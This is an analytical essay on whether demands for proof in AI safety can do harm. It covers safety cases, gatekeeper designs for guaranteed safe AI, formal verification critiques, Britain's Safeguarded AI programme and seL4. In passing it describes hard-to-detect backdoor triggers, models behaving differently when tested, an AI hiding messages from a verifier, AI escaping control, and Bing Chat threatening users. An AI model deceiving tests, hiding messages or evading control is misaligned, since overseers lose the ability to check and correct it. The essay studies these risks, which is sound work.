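# Can Demands for Certainty in AI Safety Be Counterproductive?

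## What a demand for certainty asks for, and how it could do harm

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or unintended behaviour. In this field, a demand for certainty requires proof, a guarantee or evidence beyond serious doubt before anyone acts. Some people apply this demand to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They say a company should not build or release such a model until it can show that the model is safe. Others apply it to safety measures, and say that a filter or a new law should wait until somebody has shown that it works, or that the danger it is meant to address exists.

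Strict standards have a good record in engineering. Regulators hold aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices to exceptionally rigorous certification, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparably dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as high. In support, it notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

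But waiting for proof has its own risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Whether a demand for certainty can make people less safe depends on how much assurance it requires and what happens in the meantime.

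### Grades of assurance

Few people who work on AI safety take "safe" to mean free of all risk. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Even very worried researchers don't require zero risk. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* counts an AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks) as safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. In practice, a demand for certainty is a demand for some level of assurance, and these levels vary considerably.

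Test results are the weakest evidence of safety. Developers run a model on a set of inputs, often with the help of "red teams" who try to provoke bad behaviour. This can reveal failures, but a clean result covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Some models can also now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to an announcement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* carried by the news agency AAP.

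A statistical bound uses a sample to estimate how high a rate could plausibly be. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Confidence in that bound is fairly low, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without incident. At 95 per cent confidence, the same test shows only that the rate is below about three per million. The bound also stops applying when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

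A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines one for AI as "a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe". It can combine tests, statistical bounds and proofs, so its strength depends on its contents. Unlike a bare number, a safety case requires the developer to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, and critics can challenge each step.

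A formal proof, the strongest grade, shows in machine-checkable steps that a system meets a written specification, given stated assumptions. The specification states exactly what the system must or must not do. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by how many hostile situations they cover, from the inputs testers tried, through inputs drawn from an assumed distribution, to every possible input. Its proof covers every possible input for the layer of software through which an AI agent acts. The proof does not cover the operating system or hardware underneath, where the paper recommends other protections.

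Many specifications concern effects in the world, such as that no person comes to harm. Proving that a system meets one also requires a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and the guarantee holds only relative to that model. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour such proofs, state this explicitly and give a formula for how confidence falls over time. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then confidence in a system proved safe over n steps should be at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand per day, that is only about 69 per cent after a year. They also rate methods of checking on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. A level 9 method gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be zero relative to the world model, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.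 They think strong guarantees start at level 8, where a tester at least knows how much of the space of possibilities remains unexamined.

Level 10 is still not certainty about the world, and the reason applies to every grade. An argument for safety gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and set out the full probability:

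P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Calling the catastrophe impossible would barely lower this, because that claim holds only if the report's argument is sound. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones.

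Any single argument for safety could be flawed, but two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed. Past a certain point, therefore, someone who wants more safety gains little by lowering one argument's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, and may gain a lot from a separate line of evidence or a separate safeguard.

### Safeguards, activities and warnings

People say "prove it first" about three quite different things, with opposite results.

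The effect of a demand for certainty depends on whether it applies to a safeguard, a dangerous activity or a warning. If a landlord will not fit smoke alarms until someone proves that they detect every fire, the tenants have no alarms in the meantime, and the hazard remains. If an inspector keeps a new fairground ride closed until the operator shows that it is safe, the operator loses some fares, but no riders are hurt. If a driver hears the brakes grinding and will not pull over until a mechanic proves that they are about to fail, the driver keeps driving on brakes that may fail.

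The difference lies in the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and what happens by default if they cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues would place the burden on developers once an AI system passes some threshold of risk or capability, so that a dangerous system stays switched off if the proof is missing. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the burden should depend on how much harm an error would do. In a comparison he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, an emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both are right, given the harm that the opposite mistake would do. Price's rule for warnings of disaster is that the greater the possible damage, the lower the bar for taking the risk seriously.

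The obvious objection is that a large enough imagined disaster would then justify forbidding almost anything. Price agrees in general, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. He accepts that this answer depends heavily on the experts.

International law already contains a rule about acting on uncertain warnings. Principle 15 of the *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* provides that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The rule is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it applies only when the threatened damage is grave and the measure is worth its cost, and it rules out only one reason for delay.

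In AI policy, the same dispute is about "evidence-based policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call it "counterproductive" to postpone rules on transparency and accountability because the evidence for them is thin. But the people they criticise don't all ask for the same thing. One group of seventeen researchers wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", and a duty to publish test results commits a government to little. The two sides may therefore disagree less about that kind of rule than their language suggests.

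Real cases often mix the categories, so nobody can judge a demand for certainty from its wording alone. Suppose a company has a filter that blocks most, but not all, requests for help with biological weapons, and a critic insists that the company prove the filter works before relying on it. The demand removes a protection if the company would release its model anyway, but it holds back the release if the release depends on the filter. A new law is ambiguous in the same way, because people who fear the technology see it as a safeguard, while people who fear bad regulation see it as a risky activity.

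### What makes a demand counterproductive

A demand for certainty is counterproductive when it leaves total risk higher than an alternative that people would actually have adopted. Total risk includes any that moves elsewhere, for instance to a less careful competitor. A demand isn't counterproductive just because it is expensive or irritating, or because the proof never arrives, so long as the dangerous activity stays off in the meantime. The comparison is misleading if it assumes that everyone would wait patiently, which makes any demand look good, or that every easy precaution would work as advertised, which makes any demand look foolish.

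A demand for certainty could do harm in four ways. One is by steering research toward what people can prove or measure and away from what would lower the risk most. Casper and colleagues describe how this happens with prejudice in language models. Training a model not to make harmful statements about a group of people is relatively easy, and so is showing that the training worked. Subtler biases in the model's associations persist and are harder to study, so a policy based only on firm evidence will tend to leave them unaddressed.

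The most familiar way a demand for certainty can do harm is by delaying action. Less obviously, waiting for evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web search assistant that occasionally turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on what had gone wrong. A rule requiring such reports would have produced one, but anyone who insists on good evidence of AI incidents before supporting that rule may wait a long time, because the companies hold the evidence and have little reason to share it.

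Even when a developer meets the demand, the result can be false confidence, because people may rely on proof of a narrow claim as if it supported a broad one. Safety engineers call a version of this "paper safety". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion already reached. The developer produces the required document, but the system is no safer than before, and people may now take more risks with it.

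Finally, a demand for certainty could do harm by creating pressure to hide bad news. If an honest finding would halt a company's work, the people responsible for the finding have a reason to reach a different one. The best testimony comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the safeguards it thinks more capable models need. He writes that under the old version, the company faced "enormous" pressure to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of pressure but not of concealment. He was also explaining why he wanted the old requirements removed. He fears that focusing on a handful of measures against theft of the company's models may have drawn effort away from many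 small, unglamorous security improvements. But he also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant than they would otherwise have been to "jailbreaks", the tricks by which users get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thinks this worked because the jailbreak target was ambitious but achievable, whereas some later targets were out of reach.

### Three camps

Advocates of provable safety hold that powerful AI needs mathematical guarantees. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark asks that harm be "impossible according to the laws of physics", because trying to prevent it is not enough against a superintelligent adversary.

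Advocates of safety cases say developers should argue, with evidence, that risk is below an agreed level. They disagree about method. Feakins and colleagues object that in much of the AI work, the argument is built only when a system is ready to deploy, instead of from the start of its design.

The pluralist camp favours combining partial safeguards, each of which lowers a risk without removing it or proving an upper bound on it. The camp usually illustrates this with the "Swiss cheese" diagram, which Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* takes from the International AI Safety Report. Each slice represents a safeguard with holes, and when several are layered, one may catch what another lets through.

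The borders between these positions are not sharp. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues only that the mathematical programme is worth serious investment, which a pluralist could accept. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects to the stronger claim that strong guarantees against major AI threats are possible in the near term.

### The price of waiting

A made-up example shows what these camps have to weigh when people demand certainty about a safeguard. Suppose a hazard does 100 units of damage a year. A partial measure, available now, would prevent 40 of those units each year. A proven measure would prevent 95, but it won't be available for 5 years. The example ignores the cost of the measures.

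If people wait for the proven measure, they forgo removing 40 units a year for 5 years, or 200 units in total. They gain from waiting only if the partial measure would have delayed the proven one, which it could do by using the same money and researchers, or by calming the public so that nobody presses for anything better. Each year of delay loses 55 units, because the partial measure removes 40 and the proven one would remove 95. Waiting is therefore better only if adopting the partial measure would delay the proven one by more than about 3.6 years (200 divided by 55). If the proof is 10 years away instead of 5, waiting forgoes 400 units and the threshold doubles to about 7.3 years. The case for acting now gets stronger the longer the proof takes, and proofs tend to take longer than their advocates expect.

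This calculation works for recurring losses such as road deaths or fraud, where a good year can offset a bad one, but not for a single irreversible loss. Suppose the hazard is one event that will have a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything when it comes. The partial measure cuts that chance to 6 per cent and the proven one cuts it to 0.5 per cent. If the event comes after three years, the proven measure is too late, and those who waited for it face a 10 per cent risk when they could have faced 6. If it comes after six years, and the partial measure has delayed the proven one by two, they face a 6 per cent risk when they could have faced 0.5, which is twelve times as high. No saving of 200 units offsets that extra risk, because there were no losses in the earlier years for the partial measure to reduce. The threshold of 3.6 years therefore doesn't apply, and a short delay may be harmless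 or fatal depending on when the event comes.

People can sometimes choose when the danger begins. If it begins when they switch on a powerful system, they can leave the system off until the proven measure arrives. Waiting would then mean forgoing five years of benefits and risking that somebody else switches one on first.

The 40 per cent figure is also hard to check. For a hazard that occurs every year, accident records soon show whether a partial measure removes 40 per cent of the damage or 4 per cent. No such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the provable-safety camp believes the true figure is close to zero against a sufficiently capable AI.

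## The proposal to require mathematical guarantees for powerful AI

The most developed plan for putting powerful AI under mathematical guarantees is "guaranteed safe AI", a family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. In these designs, a powerful AI proposes actions rather than taking them directly. A simpler program, which advocates call a gatekeeper, allows each action only after checking that it stays within agreed limits. If the check is reliable, nobody needs to understand how the AI chose an action or trust its motives.

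### How the gatekeeper works

The check uses the world model and specification described in the previous section, along with a verifier. The verifier determines whether the proposed action meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the rigor of each component separately. They rate world models from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the AI's training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proven to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5 no model is needed, because the specification holds in every possible world.

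Specifications are graded from 0 to 7. Level 1 relies on a panel of human judges, and level 2 on rules in ordinary language that another opaque AI interprets. Level 3 uses handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties. Level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context. The verifier's scale includes, in ascending order, standard sets of tests, automated attacks, methods that would cover every input if they ran forever, and firm bounds and proofs. A proof holds only relative to the world model, so a high grade for the verifier doesn't make up for a low grade for the world model.

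While the system is running, a monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicted. If the two differ, a simpler backup controller takes over. Switching everything off is not always possible; a self-driving car, for example, needs some controller while it is moving. Operators can also approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass the check again or stop.

### A heated tank

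Suppose an AI runs the heater on a tank of chemicals that become dangerous above 50°C. Once a minute, it proposes either heating the tank or leaving the heater off, based on whatever it learned in training.

The specification is that the temperature never goes above 50 degrees. The world model contains three statements: a minute of heating raises the temperature by between 1 and 3 degrees; in the first minute after the heater goes off, leftover heat can add up to 1 degree more; and after that, the tank gets no warmer. The backup controller keeps the heater off.

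The verifier can now work backwards from the 50-degree limit. Leftover heat may add a degree, so a minute of heating must end at 49 or below. Heating adds at most 3 degrees, so it must start at 46 or below. The gatekeeper therefore approves heating at 46 or below and refuses it otherwise. If the tank starts below 50 with the heater cold, no sequence of proposals can take it past 50, however clever the AI is. This proof is complete and short enough for level 10. The world model and the specification would each be at about level 3.

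The guarantee has a price. At 47 degrees a minute of heating would often do no harm, but the gatekeeper refuses it anyway.

The monitor may also detect an error in the model too late. Suppose that half the liquid leaks out, so that heating now adds 6 degrees a minute. If the tank is at 40 degrees, it reaches 46 after a minute, the monitor detects a rise that the model had ruled out, and the backup takes over in time. But if the tank is already at 46, it reaches 52 before the monitor detects the error. A backup therefore needs to rely on weaker assumptions than the main system does. One example is a fuse that cuts the power at 45 degrees, whatever the model predicts.

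The specification can fail too. If it refers to the thermometer reading instead of the temperature, an AI that also controls the stirring could satisfy it by keeping cool liquid around the thermometer. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally tracks the real goal well may stop tracking it once a system optimizes for the measure. They also acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as AI systems become more general. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, because the harm depends on what happens after someone takes the advice.

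### The claim that only proof will do

Dalrymple and colleagues present their designs as part of a portfolio that also includes methods that take fewer resources but are weaker. Two of the group, Tegmark and Omohundro, had made a stronger claim a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they propose that powerful computers should run only code that comes with a proof of its own safety. Neural networks, the opaque systems behind modern AI, would discover useful methods, and other tools would rewrite those methods as ordinary code whose properties people can prove. AI would also find the proofs. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof-checking program, which can be as short as 300 lines.

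To show how this would work, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who try to use AI to design and release a deadly virus. The design software would not produce the virus, the data centre's chips would not run uncertified software, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the sequence and the drones would not spread it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's paper contains two versions of the claim that proof is the only path. The first, that only proof can guarantee safe and controlled AGI, is close to true by definition. The second, that proof is probably the only way to avoid a risk to human survival, is much stronger because, as they accept, a world without guarantees might still turn out to be safe. Only the second version would justify holding back all powerful AI until it is proven safe.

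They support it with the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they argue, any safety property that can't be proved can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may find out how.

The theorem shows that if a fully described machine is safe, a proof of its safety exists. But people never learn that no proof exists, only that nobody has found one, so the lack of a known proof does not show that a machine is unsafe. Even a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states, which is too many to check one by one, and there may be no shorter way to find a proof.

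### Why one gap might be enough

The practical case for demanding proof therefore depends on what a powerful AI would do with an unproved system. The first step in that case is that testing has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that someone can plant a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect, so that even a very thorough tester would find nothing wrong.

The next premise is that a clever adversary will find whatever gap the testers missed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains why in a 2017 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thinks the adversary matters less than optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for unusual outcomes. Suppose one input in a billion makes a system misbehave. A thousand users who each type a hundred ordinary inputs have about a one in ten thousand chance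 of hitting it, but someone who searches for it may find it in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky calls the habit of designing for such searches the "security mindset", a phrase he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. According to *Security mindset*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, it requires a positive argument that the system is secure, with as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain. Ten independent assumptions that are each 99 per cent certain leave about 90 per cent confidence in the whole, and fifty leave about 61 per cent. This counts against sloppy safeguards, but also against a proof about the physical world whose world model contains hundreds of assumptions.

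Ordinary security can usually work despite gaps. Testing laboratories rate a safe by how many minutes it holds out against an expert with tools, because the owner expects guards to arrive before then. A flawed safeguard can work the same way if it slows an attacker down or makes the attack visible. Advocates of provable safety reply that a superintelligent attacker would be too fast and too well hidden for anyone to catch. If so, their argument is strong for superintelligence but much weaker for the systems that come before it.

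### The logistic curve

Partial measures might help a little, but not enough to matter. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) argues this with the story of a start-up that builds trading drones and whose boss doesn't take security seriously. The odds against the drones being secure are a million to one. Tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, which is still hopeless. But if a project starts with a 15 per cent chance of success, the same sort of help might raise it to 30 or even 80 per cent.

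The mathematics is that of the logistic curve. If x is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose one unit of effort adds 1 to x. At the bottom of the curve, going from −6 to −5 raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.67 per cent. In the middle, going from 0 to 1 raises it from 50 to 73 per cent, an increase about 55 times as large. If AI safety is at the bottom of the curve, a modest safeguard changes almost nothing, and might do net harm by making people relax.

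Using this curve to dismiss partial measures has two problems. The first is that effort accumulates. A field that starts at −6 needs six units of effort to reach an even chance, and the first unit is as necessary as the last. The curve is therefore a reason to continue after one small safeguard, but not to skip it, unless later work can't build on it. The second is that the curve also applies to research on proofs. If a working gatekeeper is very unlikely to arrive in time, a year of work on it also moves the probability very little.

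Nobody knows the value of x. If someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the field is at −6 and a 10 per cent chance that it is at 0, one unit of effort is worth about 2.7 percentage points on average, more than six times its value at −6. Nearly all of that comes from the 10 per cent chance that the field is at 0. Someone would therefore have to be very sure that the field is near the bottom of the curve to use the curve as a reason to dismiss partial measures. Karnofsky, for one, rejects the logistic picture.

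Researchers could gather evidence on this question by setting attackers of increasing skill against the same safeguards and measuring how quickly the safeguards fail. If each added safeguard stops a large share of the remaining attacks, even as the attackers improve, the field is probably somewhere near the middle. If skilled attackers get through whatever the defenders add, it is probably near the bottom.

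Such tests could not measure how close the defenders are to succeeding. At log-odds of −6 they succeed about once in 400 attempts, and at −9 about once in 8,100, so in either case they would most likely fail every one of a few dozen trials. The attackers would also be people or existing AI systems, standing in for the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky.

### Whether the model can match the world

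The sharpest critics of guaranteed safe AI are people who like formal proof. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that even a small AI model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, largely agrees but considers the point irrelevant because, as she explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the guarantees concern the world model and not the inside of a large AI. In the tank example, for instance, nobody analysed the AI.

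Hatfield-Dodds has another objection that is harder to answer. He argues that a proof relying on a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, another critic, uses the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example. Engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software.

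Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it is a "sound over-approximation", meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for more. The tank's model, for example, gave a range for the heating rather than an exact figure. This also answers Dickson's complaint that a guarantee would need complete data about the starting state of the world, because an upper limit on the temperature can be guaranteed without knowing the position of every molecule.

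Her real-world example is less conclusive. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot then beat some of its human opponents. As Ammann points out, nobody had a certified limit on the simulation's error. The example shows that a simple model can be good enough for table tennis, but it doesn't provide a guarantee.

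In a comment under Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the idea of useful sound over-approximations "risible". In the tank example, a model in which a minute of heating might add anything up to 100 degrees would certainly be true, but the gatekeeper would then never allow any heating. Many models of a tank could be both true and useful, but there may be very few such models of people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for a set of possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities. A wider set is more likely to include what people actually do, but it also forces the gatekeeper to refuse more actions.

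Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks the approach suits scientifically well-understood, non-chaotic fields such as electricity grids and supply chains, but she does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots. The leading companies sell chatbots and general assistants, so requiring such a proof before any powerful AI may operate would amount to a ban on most of them. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about near-future AI in general when they discuss importance.

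Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up, and that secure power grids and software would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. This is a good reason to fund the work, but not to delay everything else until proofs are available, because on this account proof is one more partial measure.

The two sides come closest to a concrete test in their dispute over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that design software would produce only designs provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, given that the role of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

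The defenders then gave different answers. Omohundro said he and Tegmark had meant only a proof that the machine makes nothing outside a list of sequences approved by a safety board. This looks achievable, but it is much weaker than what they wrote in 2023, and the safety of the listed sequences would depend on the board's judgement. Ammann proposed rejecting any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that a full defence of this kind is beyond present capabilities. Her proposal would not cover toxins or crop diseases, which can do harm without infecting people.

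The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how strong the guarantees should be. Dickson accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero and says that rough estimates would be a much more reasonable aim. Ammann replies that a proof can also establish a limit, for example that the chance of a component overheating is at most 1 per cent. Such a limit is useful for a component, but it would be a poor guarantee for a system that could end civilization, and it falls far short of Tegmark's aim of making harm physically impossible.

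Two further difficulties lie outside the proof. An AI might hide a harmful message inside an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes that the verifier also prove that only one answer meets the requirements. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But many useful tasks, such as writing a report, have no single correct answer. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that their machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann points to cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the problems researchers still have to solve.

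Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds and the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues all favour a portfolio of research. They disagree much less about funding work on proofs than about whether anyone should have to wait for the results.

### Can anyone prove such things at all?

Some sceptics think that the search for safety proofs is hopeless in principle. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Safety seems to be such a property. For example, a program might carry out some unknown calculation and open a gas valve if the calculation ever ends. A general method for predicting whether such programs will open the valve would also predict whether any calculation ends, which Turing showed is impossible.

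This rules out a universal scanner that correctly classifies any AI system as safe or unsafe. A gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every system correctly, because it can reject any that it cannot verify as safe. It might accept only programs that stop after at most a thousand steps, and check each one by running it in isolation. It would reject many harmless programs, but would never approve one that opens the valve. The code that Tegmark and Omohundro propose works on a similar principle. Whoever writes the program must supply the proof, which is easy to check even when it is hard to find. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro compares this with chip-making, where engineers follow design rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable.

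*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues more broadly that proving a system safe would be impossible even if somebody built a safe one. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts such proofs partly because one based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. He adds that an AI that could be proved safe might need so much computing power that nobody could build it.

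Neither of these has been proved, but the second raises the practical question of how much ability a system would lose if it were designed to make proofs about it possible. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss, because they think neural networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. So far the evidence favours him, since the leading AI models are still neural networks and nobody has turned one into verified code.

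### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical attempt at the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA initially aimed to build a gatekeeper and to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

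Much of the early work was theoretical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities. Together they are meant to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems could use to write world models, specifications and proofs. Other teams are working on software, tools for human reviewers, and ways to decide whose idea of acceptable risk a specification should contain.

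ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a new organization that would train AI to do this sort of work, but it cancelled the plan in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA redirected the money to the mathematical tools.

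Later ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for AI that would control physical systems under guarantees. The round was meant to show a safer way to offer powerful AI to the public than an open chat service. The idea depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, since a gatekeeper does little good if people can get the same abilities without one. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this hypothesis.

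Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. For the first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check.

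The results so far are preliminary. One team has interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built mathematical models of their work and begun to develop tools with industrial partners. ARIA has not reported a finished gatekeeper controlling a real system. A call for cybersecurity projects closed in July 2026, and ARIA said it would name the winners in the coming months. It has since opened a rolling call for security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams it funds will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify.

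In this case, the pursuit of guarantees doesn't seem to have kept researchers on an unproductive path, since ARIA changed course within two years and the mathematical tools remain useful for narrower purposes. But ARIA's experience weakens the case for making all powerful AI wait for a gatekeeper, because the organization has invested most visibly in building one and no longer counts on the world adopting it in time.

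### A ban until there is consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the signatories.

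Under the statement, a dangerous activity would not go ahead until people were certain about it. The statement does not mention proof. A consensus could rest on a mathematical guarantee, a safety case or long experience with weaker systems, and the statement does not specify which of these would be enough.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, objected that the condition might be impossible to meet. He argued that nobody can show that superintelligence is safe without building it at some point, so the ban would need an authorized body to build it. He thought a government-backed monopoly on superintelligence would itself be dangerous. He and Tegmark later debated the ban on the podcast *Doom Debates*, where Tegmark argued that AI companies should have to satisfy independent experts before release, as drug companies do.

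The comparison with drugs supports Tegmark on placing the burden of proof on the company, but it supports him less on the standard of proof. Drug regulators rely on trials rather than mathematical certainty. These trials begin with a few volunteers and grow as the results come in, and some harm in an early trial is tolerable because it stays small. Ball's objection is strongest here, because a first trial of superintelligence might not stay small.

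Developers could run trials on weaker systems instead, but the results would carry over only if a more capable AI behaved the same way once it was able to escape control. A proof could avoid this problem because a design can be proved to have certain properties before it is built. Developers would still need an adequate world model and specification for a system more intelligent than themselves. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers its methods only for AI that cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles, which superintelligence might well be able to do.

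## Software that was proved correct, and what the proofs left out

Software is a good test of what happens when people insist on proof. A program is an exact mathematical object, so a proof about it needs a much simpler world model than a gatekeeper for a powerful AI would. Since the 2000s, a few groups have built working systems and proved them correct, and other researchers have searched those systems for mistakes.

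### What the seL4 proof covers

A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It controls which programs may use which parts of the computer's memory, so a bug in it can expose everything else on the machine. The seL4 kernel is unusually small. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembler, the low-level code that controls the chip directly.

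In 2009 they completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires, for every possible input. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then a more detailed design, then the C code. They proved that the design allows everything the code can do, and that the specification allows everything the design allows. The code therefore can't do anything the specification rules out.

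This is a strong result. seL4's developers point out that it excludes whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. They have since added proofs that the kernel enforces security boundaries between programs. The original proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C into instructions for the chip, worked correctly. Later proofs cover those instructions directly on some processors.

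seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other assumptions. The proof starts once the kernel has loaded correctly, so it leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. It also assumes that the hardware works as specified and that the assembler code manages the chip's caches properly. An answer on the project's forum, *Which code is verified?*, adds that the proof at that time covered only one combination of settings on one processor, so a kernel built with other settings had not been proved correct.

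Hardware does not always work as it should. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read memory the chip should have kept from them. seL4's developers had to add a defence, even though their proof contained no error. They attribute seL4's remaining assumptions to the limited resources of a research project, and they warn against getting carried away by the purity of mathematical proof.

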